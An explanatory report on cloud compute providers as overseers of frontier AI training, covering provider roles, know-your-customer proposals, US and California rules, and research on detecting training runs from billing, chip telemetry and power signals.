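# Cloud providers as de facto regulators of frontier AI training

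## What cloud providers control in frontier AI training

Cloud providers build and run data centres and rent out the computers inside over a network to customers, who run their own software on them. Many developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models train them on computers rented from another company, often Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The provider can check who the customer is, see roughly what the machines are doing, forbid certain uses, protect the finished model and switch the service off. These powers resemble a regulator's, although legislatures did not grant most of them.

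"Compute" means computing power, and a compute provider is any company that gives others large-scale access to it, whether or not computing is its main business. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, which in this report are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AI developers typically buy infrastructure as a service (IaaS) from them, renting processors, storage and networking to run their own software. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a frontier training run is the computation that produces such a model.

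### What a training run needs

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software feeds the model huge quantities of data and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. No single chip could finish the job in a useful time, so the software divides the work among many thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar specialised chips. The chips must keep exchanging results, and a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. With the technology of 2024, a large run therefore needed its chips in one place, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) pointed out. The paper, which examines cloud providers as intermediaries between AI companies and the state, put the usual size of a frontier cluster at thousands to tens of thousands of chips.

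That figure is already out of date. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to an OpenAI research vice-president cited in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) places the site in Abilene and says the run lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The low end of the cost range is based on 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days at $2.50 per GPU-hour ($540 million), and the high end on 120 days at $3.50 (about $1 billion). Since the hourly prices are assumptions and the duration has no stated source, the range indicates only the order of magnitude.

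Electricity also limits training. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects OpenAI's next model to take 400,000 GPUs. Infobae estimates that these would fill about 5,556 racks of 72 chips, with each rack drawing 140 kilowatts. It adds 50% for cooling and other systems, for a total of about 1.2 gigawatts. On the same assumptions, 100,000 GPUs need roughly 0.3 gigawatts. Few buildings in the world can handle such a load, which gives whoever controls the building some control over the training run.

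### Renting, leasing and owning

Developers get access to such buildings in several ways, which differ in who has control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses more of these ways than most developers do and described them in its IPO prospectus, published on 26 October 2026.

Most of Anthropic's named suppliers are hyperscalers. It rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The contracts contain take-or-pay commitments, which are promises to pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not the customer uses it. Google's contract has the largest minimum, at $121.3 billion, followed by Amazon's at $110.0 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion, according to figures from an amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A developer could also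 rent from a neocloud, a newer provider such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. A neocloud can cut off a customer's access to computing just as a hyperscaler can, but it has fewer other businesses, so it is likely to depend more on any one large customer.

Anthropic rents GPUs from a competitor, SpaceX, which owns a large data centre called Colossus and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a deal under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 GPUs, and either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. The two companies have since expanded the deal. Forlini gives a total of up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for the agreements they made between May and October 2026, compared with about $45 billion for three years at the original rate.

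Anthropic has also begun to lease dedicated sites under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Partner companies will find the land, power and buildings and continue to manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the compute inside for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Forlini describes this as the company essentially standing up its own data centres, which slightly overstates Anthropic's role. The programme reduces Anthropic's dependence on companies that compete with it, but an outside firm still controls each site.

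Only a developer that owns and runs its site has no outside provider. Google is in this position because it operates its own cloud, and so is xAI at Colossus, under SpaceX's ownership. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave Meta as their example of a company that keeps its computers mainly for its own use. They wanted the same rules to apply to such firms, so that no company could escape oversight by not counting itself as a customer. A rule can require Google to keep records about itself, but there is no longer an independent provider to check them.

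As of late 2026, the public record makes it fairly clear that OpenAI trained its flagship model in Abilene. It is vaguer about Anthropic, because knowing the company's suppliers doesn't establish where it trained its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic runs its capacity as one shared pool across four chip families and publishes no breakdown between them, so outsiders cannot tell which provider hosted which run.

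### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, a provider uses guards, locks and firewalls to keep unauthorised people away from the servers that hold a model's weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that these measures would probably stop opportunistic attackers if the customer also took precautions, but did not expect them to stop expert attackers with money and patience.

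As a record keeper, the provider stores how many chips each customer used and for how long. It already needs most of this information for billing. If a model later causes harm, investigators could use these records to trace the model to the company that trained it. Heim and colleagues propose that in many cases the provider release information only when an existing legal power requires it.

Verification takes more effort, since the provider has to compare what a customer claims with what the machines did. Suppose developers must notify the government of any run above a certain size, and one reports training several small models instead of a single large one. The provider can check whether the pattern of use fits that report. According to the 2024 assessment, providers could probably recognise the type of a large workload and estimate how much computation it used. Without looking at the developer's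 code or data, they could not establish what data it had used or whether it had run a particular safety test.

A cloud provider acts as an enforcer by withholding compute. In the simplest case, it refuses to start a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It can also slow a customer's access during an investigation. Providers routinely revoke accounts, so they are able to cut customers off. In 2024, however, stopping one particular model would have required the provider to inspect code or data, so a refusal may affect much more than the offending model.

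Heim and colleagues noted that a developer could defeat these checks by splitting its work among several providers, each of which would see only a harmless fraction, and they asked for common reporting standards to prevent this. By 2026, work was being split this way without any attempt to evade the checks. Anthropic spreads its work over at least four suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons and uses its own software to decide which chips run each job, so no supplier sees all of the work.

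### Law, contract and ability

Whether a provider must, may or merely can do these things depends on where its power comes from. For example, a provider might refuse to start a large run until the developer has notified the government. If a statute requires the refusal, the provider breaks the law by letting the run go ahead. If only the contract provides for it, the provider has a right to refuse, which it may waive. If neither the law nor the contract mentions the matter, the provider can still refuse because it operates the machines. The developer may then claim damages, but only after the run has been stopped or prevented.

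Compute providers have had legal duties for years. Heim and colleagues mention European data protection law and the laws that require providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Fewer duties specifically concern AI training. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to computing power by companies from restricted countries, and several know-your-customer (KYC) proposals would require providers to identify their large customers. The reporting duty that Heim and colleagues referred to came from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

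Contracts extend providers' control further. A provider's acceptable-use policy (AUP) prohibits certain uses of its service, and Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add safety conditions to these policies on their own initiative. The 90-day exit in the Colossus agreement is also a contractual power, potentially a strong one, though nothing in it concerns safety.

"De facto regulator" here means a company that exercises power over AI training through contract and technical ability, without a legal duty to do so. This can be hard to distinguish from legally required enforcement, which may also work through contracts. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes an arrangement in which the state requires firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with third parties and to pressure or punish those who break the rules. One workable test is whether the provider could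 waive the rule for a valued customer, which a legal mandate would not allow.

Lawyers worry about this same freedom in private regulators. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) cites the observation that such firms are neither agents of the state with a duty to serve the public nor bound by the norms of public service. A legal mandate would not fully solve the problem, since Van Loo warns that a badly designed one would itself create a wide area of unaccountable authority.

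### When the law should make a gatekeeper act

A gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent another's misconduct by withholding a service the other needs. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), the standard account of when the law should penalise gatekeepers for failing to prevent misconduct, sets four conditions for doing so. Kraakman was writing about lawyers, accountants and others whom the law enlists as "de facto cops on the beat". Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) quotes the conditions word for word and applies them to the internet. Some of these conditions fit compute providers better than others.

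Regulating through gatekeepers requires "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". Online, gatekeepers became attractive to lawmakers because individual wrongdoers were hard to find and had little money to lose. A frontier developer, by contrast, is a large company with a known address and a great deal to lose, and the state can fine it directly. The condition is easier to meet when a customer hides behind a foreign shell company, or when the harm is so great that no fine could match it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if combining it with the direct liability of firms and individuals deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very difficult to show to sceptical policymakers.

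Kraakman's next condition is "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives". The law adds little where a gatekeeper would act anyway. Providers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their customers' secrets, so the case for compelling them to act as securers is weaker than the case for compelling them to act as enforcers. Enforcement conflicts with their financial interests. Laidlaw observes that gatekeepers usually gain nothing from the misconduct they could prevent, which is much of the reason for trusting them. But a compute provider earns fees for every hour of a training run, including one that breaks the rules, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic.

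Early internet law gives providers another reason not to monitor their customers. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases over users' online posts. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe as a passive distributor and found it not liable. Four years later another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it had tried to screen its message boards. Congress soon overrode the Prodigy decision by statute, but wherever voluntary monitoring creates liability, providers are still safest not knowing what their customers are doing.

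The third condition is probably the hardest for compute providers to meet. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". A developer with four suppliers and leased sites of its own has alternatives, though it is less clear how quickly it could use them. Anthropic reports that demand for its products has consistently exceeded the compute it has, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a developer that lost a major supplier might wait a long time for a replacement of the same size. One provider's refusal could therefore seriously delay a training run. The other providers would also have to refuse to prevent the run permanently, and even then a developer that owns its site would be unaffected.

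Finally, Kraakman required "gatekeepers whom legal rules can induce to detect misconduct at reasonable cost". Compute providers seem to meet this requirement better than most candidates. Far fewer companies can host a frontier run than there are banks already checking their customers under similar rules, as Heim and colleagues note, and these companies already collect much of the necessary data. But Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent parties, and AI developers face an unusual kind. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, and may use what they learn to compete with it. The usage records that a verifier would study contain much the same information.

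## Know-your-customer checks for large compute customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a business takes to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. US law requires banks to make these checks, mainly to detect money laundering and terrorist financing. Cloud companies that rented out advanced AI chips had no such duty when Egan and Heim (2023) proposed one in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The US Commerce Department proposed a different scheme in January 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), but it appears never to have become a final rule. California's legislature passed another in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

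### From opening an account to closing it

Egan and Heim propose that a provider first identify a corporate customer by asking for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a list of directors and a tax number. The provider would then verify the answers, for example against government registries. Both steps come almost unchanged from banking, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run will already have given its bank most of this information.

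The provider also has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the customer. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's test, which covers anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. If five people each own a fifth, none meets the ownership test, so the provider must work out who exercises substantial control. Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, make this harder. Egan and Heim expected a new federal requirement that companies report their owners to make it easier, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

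Asking about the customer's purpose is harder to adapt from banking. A bank sees the amount and recipient of each payment, while a compute provider rents out machines on which the customer runs its own software. Egan and Heim would have providers ask for a general description of the planned work and details of anyone the customer sublets capacity to. They concede that providers would struggle to check the description. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

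The provider uses these answers to assign a risk level, as banks do when they decide which customers need closer scrutiny. Egan and Heim's warning signs include sanctions, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations that face special export restrictions. Another sign is a request for far more compute than developers typically use for current leading models. Any developer that advances the frontier may eventually make such a request, so its size alone does not show that the customer is dangerous.

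Monitoring continues after the account opens. A bank looks for unusual payments, and a compute provider would look for a contract that grows unexpectedly or use that does not fit the stated purpose. The provider also keeps records for investigators. The Commerce Department proposed keeping them for at least two years after the customer last used or closed the account. That may be too short, since a developer can keep using a model long after it stops renting the machines that trained it.

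The last steps are to report certain customers to the government and, where necessary, to refuse or stop service. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department (Heim and Egan, 2023), says that cloud providers have an advantage here over chip sellers. A provider can withdraw computing power at any time, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip from abroad. But cutting off a customer does not retrieve model weights that the customer has already copied elsewhere.

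### What providers already ask

The US Department of Commerce asked in 2021 how cloud companies identified their customers. Respondents described no common standard, though providers normally required an email address and a payment method. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that providers also routinely collect names and addresses. These details help a provider collect payment but do not establish who owns the customer.

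Large orders probably receive more attention. A customer that wants tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute usually has to negotiate with a sales team, and Egan and Heim suggest that providers may already do something like KYC at that stage to make sure they get paid. In the lower of its two cost estimates, Commerce assumed that a fifth of the main US providers had already set up an identification programme. Both are assumptions, and neither shows what Amazon, Microsoft or Google asks of a large customer in 2026. Microsoft's public call for KYC rules in 2023 doesn't show this either, because it concerned a future requirement.

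A cloud provider can identify OpenAI or Anthropic as a customer without investigating. Know-your-customer checks matter more when an unfamiliar company orders thousands of chips, or when a reseller buys capacity for customers the provider never meets.

### Egan and Heim's threshold

Egan and Heim proposed applying the full set of checks only to customers whose computing exceeds a threshold, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, so the affected customers could afford to comply.

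Providers can estimate a customer's total compute from billing records by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed of each chip. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, for example, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. The total may exceed the compute used to train the finished model, because developers also pay for experiments. Egan and Heim think a customer's total use could be two to four times the compute used for the training itself.

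For customers who add capacity gradually, the provider would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that it could complete the checks in time. If the checks were still incomplete when the customer reached the threshold, the provider would end the customer's access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers would use far less or far more than the threshold.

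The threshold would need regular revision, because a fixed one would catch more and more developers as training compute grows. Egan and Heim cite a doubling in training compute every six to twelve months, which multiplies it by between 8 and 64 over three years. Better algorithms could justify lowering the threshold, because developers would need less compute to reach the same capability, while better defences against misuse could justify raising it. In their December 2023 comment, Egan and Heim supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which was higher than their first suggestion and excluded every model then in existence.

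The scheme would apply to both American and foreign customers. Providers would keep most customer files to themselves and report only those that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Officials could also direct a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules. Heim and Egan later proposed that providers also report every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region, including use below the threshold. A sudden rise in one country might mean that developers there were splitting up large projects to avoid the checks.

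Providers would have to share customer information to detect a customer that splits its work among several of them. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

Egan and Heim left open how to treat compute that a company uses in-house. They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their own use, but called for more research and expected this to require additional authority from the president. A company has no need to verify its own identity, so only the record-keeping would apply.

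### The Commerce Department's proposal

A broader proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would have required every US infrastructure-as-a-service provider to have a written customer identification programme, whatever the size of its customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from all new and existing customers to determine which were foreign. They would then have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Each provider could have chosen its own methods, as long as they supported a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity.

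The provider also had to set out in the programme what it would do when it could not verify a customer. It could refuse the account or monitor it more closely while still trying to verify the customer, and it had to specify when it would close the account. Once a year, the provider would have certified to Commerce that the programme was up to date and reported how often it had been unable to verify a customer.

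The proposal extended these duties to foreign resellers, which buy capacity from US providers and sell it to others. A provider could deal only with resellers that ran an equivalent identification programme. If it learned that a reseller was not doing so and the reseller did not fix the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce would thus have policed companies outside the United States through their contracts with American suppliers, much as Van Loo describes.

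A separate duty would have required providers to report to Commerce any transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. It would have included the customer's identity and beneficial owner, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also have described any thefts or similar security incidents in the previous four years and how the customer protected its model weights. Allison and Triolo point out that providers would probably have to rely on customers' own answers for much of this.

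Providers could not have escaped the duty by avoiding information about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, and allowed officials to infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts. This reversed the incentive created by the Prodigy case, which had discouraged internet companies from monitoring what their users posted.

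In one of the Bureau's examples, a US company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a model of the relevant kind. Neither the same investment in an American developer such as Anthropic nor a US provider's training of its own models would have triggered a report.

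Commerce could have exempted providers with approved anti-abuse programmes from the identification rules, but not from the training reports. The Secretary of Commerce could also have ordered "special measures" to ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or countries that used American cloud services for cyberattacks. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply. Infobae estimated the length of the GPT-6 Astra run at 90 to 120 days, so a customer could have finished a run that long before its provider had to act.

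The penalties were large enough to matter to a hyperscaler. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) and twice the value of the transaction, which would be $200 million for a $100 million training contract. Wilful violations could have led to criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### The executive orders and the rule's status

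The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order directed Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. It followed the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia entered US government networks. According to Allison and Triolo, the work stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training and the duties concerning foreign resellers.

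Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. Allison and Triolo warned that heavy use of these emergency powers could provoke a court challenge that would weaken the sanctions system too. Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 and aimed to issue a final rule by the end of that year.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the specific basis for the training reports. His 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still complete the identification rules, but it seems not to have done so. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The entry relies on a March 2025 copy of the document, so it is weak evidence of the rule's status in December 2026.

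Export law did not fill the gap at first. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, without the rule, no US export control would appear to restrict providing cloud computing through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since addressed companies from restricted countries.

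### California's duties on computing clusters

California's SB 1047 would have applied KYC to domestic customers. It covered anyone who operated a computing cluster with fast internal connections that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which for a new model meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. At full speed, the smallest cluster the bill covered could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days.

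The bill would have required the operator to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time the customer came back for more compute on that scale, the operator would have had to validate the information and repeat the assessment. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and criticised its focus on the largest and most expensive models, which Egan and Heim's scheme shared.

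| | Egan and Heim | Bureau of Industry and Security | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | American and foreign, above a threshold | Basic data from all; verification of foreign customers | American and foreign, above a threshold |
| What the government receives | Reports on high-risk customers | Annual certificates and reports of foreign customers' large training runs | Records, when the state attorney general asks |
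| Records | Compute granted or refused | Kept for two years after last use or closure | Kept for seven years |
| In-house compute | Left for further research | Not covered | Not covered by the cluster duties |

### How well the checks work in banking

The experience of American banks suggests that a KYC law achieves little until the government enforces it. Egan and Heim report that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply across the industry.

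When banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers split larger sums across several days or accounts. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime in the United States. An AI developer could similarly split a project into parts that each fall below a compute threshold. This would be harder than splitting cash, which is just as useful in smaller amounts, because a large training run works best on a single group of closely connected chips.

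Banking KYC is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it covers much more than identity checks. None of these figures measures how much money laundering the checks prevent. The rise in reports after 1985 shows that banks responded to a penalty, but it doesn't show that criminals stopped laundering money.

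Some commenters on the Commerce plan doubted that it would stop anyone, arguing that experienced hackers would know how to get past an identity check. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the aim but called the measures ineffective. The objection is strongest against the plan's original purpose of stopping hackers, since a hacker needs only a small account and can quickly open another. It is weaker for customers who want tens of thousands of chips, because they have to negotiate for them and are few enough that the government could investigate each one.

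### Cost, privacy, trust and displacement

Commerce expected modest costs for each provider. It allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, to design an identification programme, and about 20 minutes, or $39, to check each new account. But it assumed only 100 to 1,000 new accounts per provider each year, which looks low for a hyperscaler with customers around the world. It estimated that the rule would reach between 25 and 1,837 companies, with the higher figure including every telecommunications reseller in the country. Egan and Heim answer the cost objection by proposing to check only the largest customers. This works for frontier training but gives up the broader aim of identifying hackers.

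The privacy objection also depends on how widely the rule applies. Commerce's definition of IaaS included proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users. The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to internet users worldwide who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. Commerce had already dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, and it would have allowed only employees who needed the records to access them.

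Egan and Heim reply that providers could monitor usage from billing data alone. This does not address the personal details in their own list of possible requirements, such as the home addresses and government identification numbers of key staff and beneficial owners.

Foreign customers may object more to where their information goes than to the checks themselves. Allison and Triolo describe a report in which French AI experts told President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allies also had reason to worry that the US government could order a hyperscaler to cut off one of their companies without explaining how it had decided. American officials could reply that the reporting would cover only a handful of companies, most of which had already volunteered to share similar information.

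Allison and Triolo propose a more substantial remedy. Developers would report to their own governments, which would exchange selected information, and American cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported. This would keep most sensitive details from the US government. The arrangement would take years to negotiate, and the participating governments would still have to decide what to do about developers from countries outside it, including China.

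Strict checks could also drive customers to providers abroad. Heim and Egan acknowledge this risk and add that global cloud companies might move business into foreign entities. They therefore oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers and want other countries to adopt similar rules. Customers had few alternatives in the short term. According to Allison and Triolo, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the $180 billion world market for IaaS in 2024. Those figures cover all kinds of cloud computing, however, and an ordinary business can change provider much more easily than a developer that needs 100,000 connected chips.

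The Commerce Department's definitions excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, after several commenters argued that including them would exceed the president's order. A customer might therefore have avoided the checks by signing with a hyperscaler's subsidiary abroad, unless Commerce treated the subsidiary as a foreign reseller.

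## How a provider can recognise a frontier training run

Know-your-customer checks rely on the customer's own account of what it wants the chips for. The provider can check this account by observing how its machines behave. These observations are probably enough to recognise a large training run that the customer does not try to hide, but they are less reliable when the customer disguises the work or divides it among several providers.

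### The signals available to a provider

Heim and colleagues sorted the data that providers can collect into layers and considered how easily a customer could alter the data in each, drawing on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Signal | Current collection | What would suggest training | Can the customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours billed | All providers, for billing | Tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks or months | Hardly at all |
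| Power draw | Routine, for maintenance | A regular rise and fall | Yes, probably with a loss of speed |
| Traffic between machines | Routine, for maintenance | Repeated heavy exchanges among many chips | Yes, probably with a loss of speed |
| Traffic to the internet | Metered and sometimes billed | Very little of it | Yes, by adding traffic |
| Chip and memory utilisation | Some providers | High and fairly constant use | Yes, probably with a loss of speed |

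Training looks different from other work because each step has a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions on a batch of data. In the backward pass, the software works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and then it updates the weights. Inference, which means using a trained model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

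The chips in a training run stop to exchange results at each step, so their power draw rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second, with power falling by around 30% during the communication phase. Inference has no such regular cycle, because the serving software constantly adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones.

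A model that serves the public exchanges data with the internet all day, whereas a training run can go on for weeks with little outside traffic. But the same cluster can be used for both, and a developer may switch chips from training to serving customers when demand rises. To measure how much training took place, a provider therefore has to monitor the cluster over time.

### Estimating the size of a run

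Written out in full, the estimate that a provider can make from its billing records is:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) takes about 32,500 Nvidia H100s at 40% utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion a second, or about 3.08 × 10²¹ over the 7.776 million seconds in 90 days.

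Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of the same size and length would need around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. The formula gives about 38,000, so their figure appears to be too high.

The provider has to estimate or measure utilisation. If it assumes that the chips ran at full speed throughout, it gets an upper limit on the number of operations, which in the example is 2.5 × 10²⁶. The number format matters as well, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. For a closer estimate, the provider can read counters on the chips that record how many instructions they execute, or measure how much data moves in and out of memory.

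Take-or-pay commitments make billing records less informative, because the customer pays the same whatever it does with the chips. The provider can still use the bill to work out how large a run could have been, but not whether one took place.

### Experiments on telling training from inference

Researchers can classify ordinary workloads quite accurately from these signals. Classifiers trained on an early Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dataset of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues, who describe this work, doubted that the result would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the MIT researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, making them more uniform than real customers' jobs.

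Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range of hardware and tried to fool their own classifier. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to groups of eight data-centre chips. Every second, they recorded nine readings from the chips' built-in monitoring, such as power, temperature and memory use. The jobs included training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training.

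A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs missed some kinds of disguised training entirely. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Disguises absent from its training data are a better test, since a real customer would presumably invent its own. The classifier caught between 59% and 100% of most of these, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest group, which the researchers had designed after studying how an earlier version of the classifier worked. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several GPUs, which is encouraging because the chips in frontier training have to coordinate constantly.

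These results depend on the readings being genuine. On a shared cloud service, the customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system that reads the chips. On a dedicated cluster, the customer may control all the software and could send the provider false readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) argue in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that better classifiers don't solve this problem, and propose measuring the electricity directly with a probe that the customer doesn't control.

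Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work from the electrical signal alone with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The weight update at the end of each training step was particularly easy to recognise.

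The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training in three cases and between 48% and 88% in the other. An extra rule aimed at traces of the weight update raised detection in that case to at least 98%. They devised the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how the method would handle a new one. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a customer using them would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chip-hours to process the same data.

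A meter on the building's power supply is much easier to install than a probe on every chip, but its signal is far less detailed. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a whole data centre to test whether such a meter would be enough. Training produces a rhythm in the power draw, but the rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links become congested. A simple test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of training when the rhythm was stable but only 23% after moderate drift. A method that tracks the rhythm as it changes caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

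Each five-minute observation had a 1% false-alarm rate. A day contains 288 observations, so a building with no large training run would still produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive observations, which reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for a full day.

Only one of the eight simulated disguises, making the training steps irregular, hid a large share of the training. Its most effective form went undetected in 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still exposed 87% of the runs. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. If the same increase applied to the earlier example, the customer would need nearly 63,000 H100s instead of 32,500, and the larger order would attract the provider's attention.

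None of these experiments comes close to the scale of frontier training. The largest physical test used eight chips, while OpenAI reportedly used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, and there seems to be no published test on a cluster of even 10,000. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements but had to construct the inference part themselves. The data needed for a proper check belong to data-centre companies.

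Larger runs may be easier to detect, because the rhythm comes from many chips pausing together. On the single chip that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the rhythm changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Real buildings may be harder to monitor than the simulated one, in which a single run accounted for 90% of the peak AI load. Power equipment between the chips and the meter could also suppress the rhythm. When the relevant frequencies were almost completely suppressed in the simulation, the method detected only 45% to 63% of training. A provider could avoid some of these difficulties by placing its meters closer to the chips.

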